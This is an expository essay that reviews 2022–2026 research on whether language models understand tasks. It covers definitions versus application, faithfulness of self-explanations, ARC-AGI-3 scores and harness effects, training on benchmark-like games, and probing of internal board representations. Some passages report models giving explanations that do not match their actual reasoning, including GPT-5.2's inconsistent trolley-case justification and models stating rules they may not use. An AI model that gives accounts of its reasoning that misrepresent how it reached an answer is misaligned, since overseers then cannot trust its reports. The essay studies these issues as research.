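*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition isn't a keystone even for people. It also criticises the paper's doubling of rates, but mistakenly halves the writing and editing rates, which the paper hadn't doubled. Its other criticism is that the paper has no human comparison. Without one, it is hard to measure how much the first objection matters, because nobody knows how often people who define these concepts correctly would fail the same tasks.

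Some tasks also required more than understanding the concept. In game theory, a model might have to write a table of payoffs for which one player's equilibrium strategy mixes two actions with specified probabilities. Many people who can define an equilibrium would struggle to do this. Models failed about 71% of the writing tasks in game theory but about 16% in psychology, although each figure comes from fewer than 80 responses. In psychology, the classification questions asked whether Reddit posts showed particular biases, and the answer key was the majority view of three psychologists, so some answers marked wrong may be reasonable disagreements.

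In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing one word in an everyday reasoning problem led people and models to make similar mistakes. This casts some doubt on the idea that only models are inconsistent. But the problems didn't ask anyone to define a concept, so the study doesn't provide the missing human comparison.

Mancoridis and colleagues' measure of incoherence is more useful for tasks with many acceptable answers, because it needs no answer key. A model writes an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then classifies the text as one or the other in a separate conversation. If the classification doesn't match what the model was supposed to write, the model has made a mistake somewhere. The two didn't match about 32% of the time for GPT-4o, but less than 2% of the time for the reasoning model o3-mini. (The paper again reports double these rates.) A low rate doesn't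 prove understanding, since a model that consistently wrote and accepted haikus with eight syllables in the middle line would score perfectly.

In another automated test, models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. o3-mini's grades differed from the expected ones about 33% of the time. The LessWrong post describes this contrast as puzzling. It may arise because the models also had to grade answers into which they had inserted subtle errors, and a model can miss a small error without misunderstanding the concept.

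The closest tests on newer models measure slightly different things. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable answers. On one type of problem, with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower on listing than on judging, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.08 lower. Both models had a large gap on code. People also find it easier to recognise good answers than to list them all, so the gap isn't evidence that models fail in a way people don't.

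*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models state what a character knows or believes with how well they use that information to answer further questions, such as what the character will do. On one benchmark, a Llama model scored 99.4% at stating the information and 27.5% at using it. On another, the gaps ranged from slightly below zero to 8.5 points. The gap can therefore be very large, but its size on one test is a poor predictor of its size on another.

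### Stating and using a rule in a game

*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) scores both skills in text games. In one game, a player must choose the right weapon to defeat a guardian. The guardian's class determines the weapon's size, and the guardian's role determines its colour, so a ranger who is also a berserker might require a colossal grey weapon. The player has to infer this rule from accounts of earlier adventures. Unlike the ConceptARC examples, these accounts are meant to be enough to identify the intended rule.

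A player who tries every option can eventually win, so the main score rewards winning in few attempts. A separate score measures whether the player can state the rule. On average, people beat the strongest model by 13% on efficient play and by 30% on stating the rule. The human group had only seven members, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But if the models are further behind at stating rules than at using them, a model may have learned more than its explanation shows.

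### Whether the stated rule produced the answer

The main objection to this evidence is that a model may use one rule and state another. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves are unlikely to come from genuine introspection, and that a coherent explanation can still mislead. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the reasoning that led to the answer.

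Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule described the grid that came with it, and found that it did in more than 90% of cases for every model and format. But in the cases that matter most, a narrow rule gives the same correct grid as the intended rule, so a match doesn't show which one the model used.

Their figures contain better evidence. With the puzzles given as text, o3 got 96% of the grids right when it stated the intended rule, but only 55% when it stated a narrow rule that fitted the examples. We would expect this gap if o3 was using the rules it stated, although harder puzzles could also lead to both worse rules and worse grids.

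Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations by whether they help someone predict what a model will do next. For example, a model reads a patient's profile, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees that profile and answer, along with another real profile that differs in one or two features. It predicts the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

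(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, for a score of 0.3. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 0.11 to about 0.37. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. So the explanations contained some information about the particular model, as well as general knowledge about heart disease.

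The explanations were still far from complete. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which that principle can't explain.

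Even a faithful explanation might not score perfectly, because a model can answer the same question differently across runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns against judging faithfulness from single runs for this reason, and Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer per case. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 puzzles three times, each model's rules fell into the same class all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles. A stated rule is therefore better evidence about one attempt than about how a model generally solves a puzzle.

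### Trying the rule on new cases

A new case helps identify the model's rule only if the candidate rules give different outputs for it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied 79 small language models that had learned to turn statements into questions. They could have learned to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or to move the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules turn "The dog is asleep" into "Is the dog asleep?" But given "The dog that has barked is asleep", the first-auxiliary rule produces "Has the dog that barked is asleep?" All 79 models were perfect on sentences where both rules give the same question, but split into two groups, one for each rule, on sentences where the rules give different questions.

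An evaluator can do the same with a stated rule. In the puzzle about the middle colour, a second reader who sees only Claude's stated rule would predict 4 for the row 4 1 6, while the intended rule gives 1. The evaluator gives Claude this row in a new conversation. If Claude answers 4, that is evidence that it uses the stated rule. If it answers 1, either the stated rule didn't produce the original answer or Claude has used a different rule this time. Repeating the test with several rows and several runs would help separate these explanations.

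GPT-4 passed a similar test in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), where it classified objects by a hidden rule and also stated the rule. Its stated rules matched its classifications very consistently, even though it failed to find the true form of some rules, such as "same colour as another object", and gave long chains of simpler conditions instead. The paper concludes that the stated rules and the classifications probably came from a common source. If so, a stated rule can be wrong about the task and still predict the model's behaviour well.

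The model can also apply its own rule, but it doesn't always do so reliably. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), three older open models each defined absurdism and wrote two examples and two non-examples. When they later applied their own definitions, all three labelled all four texts absurdist, including the non-examples. The fault could lie in the definition, the texts or the labelling. It helps to narrow down the cause if a person applies the definition instead, or a program does when the definition is precise enough.

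Passing such a test doesn't prove that the model used the stated rule, because a third rule might make the same predictions. Queloz and Beckmann suggest checking for several abilities, including carrying out a task, explaining it, predicting what will happen and diagnosing errors. A shortcut that works for one of these is less likely to work for all of them.

When many moves are acceptable, a stated rule usually won't predict a single move, but it can still exclude some. Suppose a model playing the text adventure states that it never enters a dark room without a light, then enters the dark cellar carrying only a rope. It may not be following its rule, or it may be following it but be mistaken about having the lamp. Asking the model to list what it is carrying before it enters would help distinguish these cases.

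## Unfamiliar games without instructions

Most of the tests so far either supply the rules or use games that a model may have read about. A model can then do well partly from memory, and renaming the pieces only makes remembering harder. Another approach is to build new games and give the player no instructions, so that the player starts without knowing even the goal or what the buttons do.

If a player wins such a game in few moves, recall is an unlikely explanation because nobody has published a solution. Luck is also unlikely if the designers have checked that random play almost never works. The player has most likely worked out roughly what each action does and what the goal is. A model can try out any number of moves in its private reasoning, but this reduces the number of real moves it needs only if it can predict their effects. Winning after many moves is much weaker evidence of understanding,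 since it can come from trial and error.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It follows ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC. The foundation set up a small game studio, whose designers made 135 games by hand. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses another 55, which are semi-private, to test companies' models over the internet, and keeps the last 55 fully private for a competition.

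Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The games are turn-based, and depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. These levels suit the operational definition of task understanding because each new one changes the task a little.

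The designers tried to keep out anything a player could know from elsewhere. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable objects, and no conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether one program could solve both in at most half the length of two separate solutions combined. They also aimed to reject any level that random play solved more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they were less strict about first levels. Random play wins the first level of one game, *ls20*, once in 355 attempts.

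About ten members of the public tried each game once, without instructions, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* therefore describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, though this doesn't mean that most people can solve most of them. In the published results for the 25 public games, only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end.

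### Scoring by the number of actions

The foundation measures quickness by action efficiency, which means how few actions a player needs compared with people. Suppose the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and a model solves it in *a* actions. At launch, the model's score for the level was

min(1, (*h* / *a*)²).

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Without the squaring, they would get 50% and 10%, which would be too much credit for a model that mostly tried things at random. An unsolved level scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so longer thinking doesn't lower a model's score.

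Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, level 1 has a weight of 1/15, level 2 has 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. A model that matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and then gets stuck scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 15, or 10%.

In April 2026, the foundation changed the baseline from the second-best human on each level to the median of the people who completed it. In at least one level, an early choice that players had no way to judge could rule out the shortest solution, so the old baseline partly rewarded luck. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so one poor level would no longer spoil an otherwise excellent game. The formula in the technical report would allow 132%, because it applies the cap before squaring, but the text gives 115%. Together, the two changes added only about half a percentage point to scores.

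The meaning of a perfect score also changed. ARC Prize still says that 100% means matching or beating the median human on every level, but very efficient play on some levels can now make up for slow play on another, as long as the player finishes the game. Official runs also stop once a model has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The model that needed 100 actions against a baseline of 10 would now have to stop at 50 and score zero.

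### A level won on a false theory

The foundation records every action and any visible reasoning, so researchers can look for the theory behind a result. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) covers 160 replays by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The researchers wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with those strategies, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common types of failure.

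The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game *cd82*, the player has to turn a bucket and then dip it in paint to recreate a target pattern. By its sixth move, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen that one button turned the bucket and another poured or dipped paint, but it never worked out that it had to use them together to recreate the pattern.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 treated *ls20*, a game about key combinations, as the brick-breaking game Breakout and scored zero. The models certainly used recall in these runs, but it made them play worse.

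The third type of failure was to win a level without learning the game, as Opus 4.7 did in *ka59*. This game has two target outlines and two characters that the player can switch between. Opus solved the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the character it was controlling. A click may have switched control to the other character, which could easily look like teleporting. The mistake didn't matter in the first level, but the second required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus came to believe that it should "click each target to fill it", and it never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game.

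People get stuck there too. Of the ten who tried *ka59*, two finished only the first level and three didn't finish any. The replay shows that a fairly quick win can come from a false theory, and that playing one more level can show that the theory is wrong. A model doesn't always use the theory it states, but Opus played the second level as its stated theory would predict, which makes it more likely that the theory was guiding its moves.

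In *ar25*, Opus recognised within four steps that movements were mirrored, and on the second level it discovered that the mirror line could be moved. It then began to follow rules about punching holes and needing a flip, which the game doesn't have. These rules were hallucinations because the reference world here is the game's code.

The evidence about GPT-5.5 is weaker. The standard test didn't return its reasoning, so the researchers used a separate mode that drew out fuller descriptions. The model may have played differently in that mode. They concluded that Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't settle on it. Both models scored close to zero, so their scores could not have shown this difference.

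### From under 1% to nearly 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the record at 1.5% in June. By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had finished before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it also wrote the games' mechanics as algebra, including equations for reflections, which ARC Prize hadn't seen a model do.

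GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning between requests. The foundation announced its next results on 4 December, and Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
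|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting in the second harness, used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The comparison includes only people who completed the level, so on hard levels they are the better players.

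But the testers had little reason to save moves. They earned $5 for each game they finished, regardless of how many actions it took, and trying a button is often easier than thinking about it. Astra's lead in action efficiency may therefore partly reflect a more careful style of play. Style can't explain how it finished nearly every level of games it had never seen, though, since random play would almost never get through even one of the later levels.

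A score of 100% is also well above what most people achieve. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. This seems to be largely because many attempts ended before the last level.

### What the harness contributes

In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for both features in July.

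OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

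So the low official score was partly due to a memory problem. This doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned its score on the harder semi-private games. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

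François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He accepted that companies would then use different settings, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He ruled out harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format.

The technical report defends that restriction by citing a harness from Duke University. The harness, whose designers had worked with three of the public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of *tr87* but left it at 0% on *bp35*. The report concludes that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to games their designers haven't seen. But *tr87* wasn't one of the three games, so the example suggests that the harness helped with some new games and not others.

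Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the 99.9% to the surrounding software. This is true in the sense that the model and its memory produced the score together, and nobody should quote it as the model's alone. But the Provider Adapter contains no information about the games and only returns Astra's own earlier reasoning to it, whereas the software in the detective game supplied the statement that the suspect was to make.

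Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort also suggest that memory is the main obstacle. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with reasoning off. In the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest effort, 17.5% at low effort, and 35.2% with reasoning off. It probably did better with reasoning off than at low effort because, without private reasoning, the model does its thinking in its visible replies, which the standard harness lets it keep.

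Human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, so the result with the adapter is better evidence of whether Astra understood the games. The standard result also depends on how well a model decides what to write down, which is a useful but different skill. The standard harness has an advantage for comparing companies' models, because it tests them all under the same conditions.

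However, ARC Prize can't read the reasoning the adapter preserves, which is a drawback for evaluators. Astra's visible notes are easier to use. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, what they are carrying and which way they are facing. An evaluator could check each detail against the game's state, as with the notes from the Pokémon runs. ARC Prize found the notes unusually precise but doesn't report what share were true.

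ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third setup, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote programs to plan routes, model the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers didn't even have a scratch pad.

### Practice on similar games

Private games prevent a model from memorising solutions, but not from practising on similar games. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* quotes one of the designers, Lukas Donkers, who says that companies could train on the private games if they leaked. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* keeps even the name of the game secret, to make it harder for companies to prepare.

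ARC Prize suspects that models practised heavily on its two earlier benchmarks. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on one of those puzzles, it correctly took 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, so it may have trained on similar games. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement.

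Systems built to play these games can do well. Faisal reports that the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%. Its system still had to work out games it had never seen, but the score is poor evidence that it could learn anything other than ARC-AGI-3 games.

If models improved mainly by practising this kind of game, they should improve less on a different kind. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check, using puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. When a path breaks a rule, the game rejects it and highlights the squares at fault. The 17 test games are private and have 20 levels each. Scoring resembles ARC-AGI-3's, with a baseline from team members who hadn't seen the rules. The main score covers only the first five levels.

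The levels also guard against wins like the one in *ka59*. For each game, the software that generates the levels starts with a list of wrong rules a player might adopt and makes sure each is refuted by at least one level. A player could still hold a wrong rule that isn't on the list.

The Decoder reported early results in July. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it can't have discovered them by playing. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who leads the project, said this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar puzzles, though the test can't show what training data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one bad result could be an isolated case, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games.

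The full results came in September. Each model played every test game five times, which makes 85 runs and 1,700 levels.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Witness, main score | Witness, levels solved | Witness, games finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 22.8 | 203 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 23.0 | 262 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.6 | 405 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 27.6 | 389 | 10 |

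Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 29 points on ARC-AGI-3 but by only 8 on Witness. Astra scored twice as high as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 but slightly lower on Witness. We would expect both results if practice explained part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3, although points on the two scales aren't equivalent.

But the main score leaves out everything after level five, and the other columns show more progress. Opus 5 solved twice as many levels as Opus 4.8, and Astra finished ten games while Opus 5 finished two. The later levels have larger grids and mostly test whether a player can apply rules it has already found. So the newer models got better at unfamiliar puzzles in general, but by less than their ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest.

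The best of the 18 models, Claude Fable 5, solved 24% of the levels. This score sounds worse than it is because a run ends at the first unsolved level, so the models never tried most of the rest.

Ning and colleagues also tested whether the models were failing to find the rules or failing to apply them. On eight public games, telling Opus 5 the rules raised its score from 59.9 to 97.8, and it solved all five levels in every one of 40 runs. Its difficulty was therefore in finding the rules rather than applying them. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, did badly even when told the rules, improving only from 8.0 to 10.1.

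Training the small model on 22 practice games raised its score on the private games, whose rules were new to it, from 2.1 to 5.4 with reasoning switched off. The model also gained an average of 4.1 points on four other tests of discovery. Practice on one kind of game can therefore improve a model's ability to learn new ones. A model that has practised may still understand a new game well, but it is uncertain how far its ability extends beyond games of that kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, is impressed that Astra builds explicit models of the games but considers the robustness of that ability the key unanswered question.

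### Fixed rules and fixed goals

ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, so one careful experiment can show what a button does. In Werewolf, an accusation that persuades the group in one game may backfire in the next, so a player would need many games to tell whether a habit works or they were just lucky.

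ARC-AGI-3 games have hidden goals, and a game moves to the next level when the player reaches one. The player therefore gets feedback on a theory, though the feedback can mislead, as it did in *ka59*. Evaluators can also stop counting actions at that point. A government in a simulated crisis gets no such signal, so evaluators have no agreed stopping point.

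## Looking inside the model for a picture of the game

In an open-ended task, many different outputs are acceptable, including moves, speeches, notes and stated rules. Suppose one model in the text adventure calls down the cellar stairs and another waits for the humming to stop. Neither move shows where the lamp is in the model's picture of the game. If researchers could read that location from the activity inside each model, they could compare the two models regardless of their moves. They could also detect a model that makes a good move but has a false picture of the game.

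### Reading one square

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is trained to read a fact from these numbers. The standard example is *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small model called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour.

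Othello-GPT learned to predict the next move from 20 million random legal games, written only as lists of squares such as "C5". Its training data didn't include the rules or any mention of a board. Its top prediction was legal 99.99% of the time. A copy trained without any games that opened with C5 did almost as well, so the model can't simply have memorised the games.

To build a probe for one square, researchers run the model on many games and record a layer's 512 activations after each move. A program that knows the rules labels each recording "empty", "black" or "white", according to what is really on the square. A linear probe gives each activation a weight for each label, adds up the weighted activations and chooses the label with the highest total. The probabilities it gives to the three labels are

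softmax(*Wx*),

where *x* is the list of activations, *W* is the table of weights, and softmax is a function that turns totals into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights in *W* but leaves the model unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on positions that they kept out of its training.

The score means little without a comparison. A probe that always answered "empty" would be right 53% of the time. Linear probes got up to 73% right on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, because even random calculations preserve traces of the moves, and about 80% on the trained model. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, got about 75% right on the untrained copy and 98.3% on the trained model. So training made the board much easier for the flexible probe to read, but apparently not much easier for a linear one.

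The problem turned out to be the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn. A linear probe was then up to 99.6% accurate. A linear probe can't turn "mine" into "black", because that would mean combining "mine" with whose turn it is, and the probe can only add up weighted numbers. A poor score may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong labels.

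A good score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the discovery with a story in which an onlooker keeps calling out legal moves during your game of Othello. You then find a grid of two kinds of seeds that shows the exact position. The onlooker is probably using the seeds to follow the game, but might never look at them. You could find out by swapping one seed for the other kind and listening for a change in the calls.

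### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues did something similar inside the model. They took a game in progress, chose a square, and adjusted the activations from the fourth layer onwards until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. For a board with ten legal moves, for example, they took the model's ten most probable moves and counted how many were illegal and how many legal moves were missing.

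Across 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors after the edit, compared with 2.68 without it. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The model can't have memorised the legal moves for those boards, so it must have used its internal board to work them out.

Nanda and colleagues found a simpler way to make the edit. If *d* is the direction in the activations that the probe associates with "mine", they replace the activations *x* at every layer with

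*x*′ = *x* + *αd*,

where *α* sets the size of the push. The model averaged 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's colour and 0.02 when they removed a disc. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas ran the same kind of test when they changed the taxi model's internal position.

These edits work well for tasks with many good moves. Researchers can check whether the whole set of moves the model favours changes in the right way, without having to predict which one it will output.

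### A patchwork of local rules

A model can use an internal board and still rely on many shortcuts. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of an Othello model by jylin04 and others, which found "bags of heuristics" instead of a coherent world model. One heuristic might be that an empty corner is a legal move if the next square along the edge holds an opponent's disc and the square after that holds yours. With enough rules like this, a model could nearly always play legally without a general method for finding trapped discs.

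Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of shortcuts. From about halfway through a game, the model often had all the legal moves correct in an earlier layer than the one where the probe could read all 64 squares correctly. They had expected the model to work out the board first and then the legal moves. As the board fills up, an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to the internal board still changed the predicted moves in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

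People also use local rules, so using them isn't in itself a failure of understanding. But a rule learned from common patterns may fail on unusual ones. Editing a disc changes the position but not the rules of Othello, so the editing experiments don't show how the model would perform if a rule changed.

### Chess models that break rules despite a readable board

Balogh and Jelasity, whose attacks made small chess models play illegal moves, also trained probes to read the board positions represented inside the models. They concluded that these representations had no causal role in most of the models' predictions.

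Some of their evidence comes from models they trained to report the board as well as predict moves. When the models were trained on 10 million random games with next-token prediction, this extra training raised the probe's accuracy on occupied squares from 88% to 100%. But the strongest attack still succeeded in 97.6% of games, compared with 97.2% without the extra training.

They also built an attacker that chose moves to make the probe decode the board incorrectly. If the model relied on the board the probe decoded, these errors should have led to illegal moves. The attacker succeeded in 54.1% of games against the same model without the extra training, while an opponent that moved at random succeeded in 67.3%.

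For models trained on the three largest collections of games, 81% to 98% of the illegal moves made against this attacker were also illegal on the board that the probe read. (The paper describes this figure in two opposite ways, but only this reading fits its conclusion.) The models made those moves even though they contained the information needed to rule them out.

In a last test, Balogh and Jelasity calculated which small change to the activations would most damage the reported board, and which would most damage the predicted move. The two changes pointed in almost perpendicular directions in all 24 models, so a small change that damaged the reported board would have had almost no effect on the move.

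However, they didn't edit the internal board and check whether the moves changed to match, as the Othello researchers did. They also read the board from the last layer, after which a single step much like a linear probe turns the activations into probabilities for the next piece of a move. That step can't compute whether a move is legal, because legality depends on combinations of squares. A model that uses the board must therefore do so earlier, and the board in the last layer may be left over from that work. If so, we would expect the two directions to be nearly perpendicular even in a model that had used the board to choose its move.

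The choice of labels may matter too. The chess probes labelled pieces by colour rather than as "mine" or "yours", and the probe for the model in the attack example was wrong about roughly one occupied square in eight. An attacker that exploits the probe's errors won't necessarily cause the model to make errors. Chess models may also indeed use the board less, since chess is a more complicated game. Editing the middle layers of these 24 models would be a fairer test. The results so far show that a model can contain an accurate representation of the board and still break the rules, but they don't rule out that it uses the board.

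### Valid actions that a model would never choose

A model's probabilities could be an easier source of evidence than its activations, because they show how it rates every option and not just the one it picks. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) compared the two in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*. They trained versions of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to write plans for stacking blocks or flying packages between cities. Some versions learned from random valid actions, some from random valid actions that never returned to an earlier state, and some from optimal plans. On new problems of the same size, nearly all the standard versions' plans were valid.

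The researchers then stopped each plan at a random step and listed every possible next action, valid or invalid. They added each action to the plan in turn and recorded the model's activations and the probability it gave to that action. Linear probes separated valid from invalid actions almost perfectly for every kind of training, but the probabilities often did not. The table gives the results for the standard versions trained on blocks.

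| Training plans | Plans where every valid action ranked above every invalid one | Goals reached with six blocks | Goals reached with ten blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Random actions, no repeated states | 36% | 53% | 0% |
| Optimal plans | 9% | 59% | 6% |

The ranking test is strict, since a plan fails if the model ranks even one invalid action above a valid one. It is also a poor test of understanding for a model trained on optimal plans. Such a model learns to give almost no probability to valid but wasteful actions, so it may rank them no higher than impossible ones. Its probabilities therefore don't separate what is allowed from what the training examples favoured, a problem the probes avoid.

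But accurate probes didn't mean that the models could handle larger problems. The models had trained on three to five blocks, and the last two columns show their results with more blocks. The probes still separated valid from invalid actions, yet the model trained on random actions never reached a goal. A planner also has to know which valid actions lead towards the goal, and the probes didn't test that.

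The probes detected with perfect accuracy whether the robot arm was empty, but were much less accurate about which block was on which. Emami and colleagues think this may be partly because some facts are true much more rarely than others, which makes a probe harder to train. They didn't edit the activations, so the study doesn't show whether the models used any of this information.

### Which regularities a model extends

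In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested what a model does with a small new task instead of examining what its activations contain. They call this an inductive bias probe, although it isn't a classifier that reads activations. For Othello, they gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1. They then briefly trained the model on a small sample of labelled games and looked at its predictions for other games. They repeated this with many sets of random labels.

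A small sample can be extended in many ways, so the researchers didn't mark the predictions right or wrong. Instead, they checked whether the predictions depended on the board, much as their 2024 study checked whether a model tracked the state:

- **Respecting state** means giving the same prediction for two sequences of moves that lead to the same board.
- **Distinguishing state** means that predictions for two different boards often differ across the sets of labels.

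A perfect model would score 1 on both measures. After training on Othello games, a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A copy with no Othello training before the small tasks scored 0.71 and 0.84. So learning to predict moves in 20 million games hadn't made the transformer more likely to use the board in a new task. In the other four kinds of network, training on Othello raised the first score but lowered the second.

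The models tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained models to report the whole board, the models often got some squares wrong but still reported a board with the right legal moves. They had recovered "enough of" the board to play legally, which fits the idea of a patchwork of local rules.

This conflicts less with the accurate Othello-GPT probes than it seems. A probe that is right about 99.6% of squares would read all 64 correctly only 77% of the time if its errors were independent. The models in the 2025 study may also have been weaker. The paper gives the share of their top predictions that were legal as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another, compared with 99.99% for Othello-GPT.

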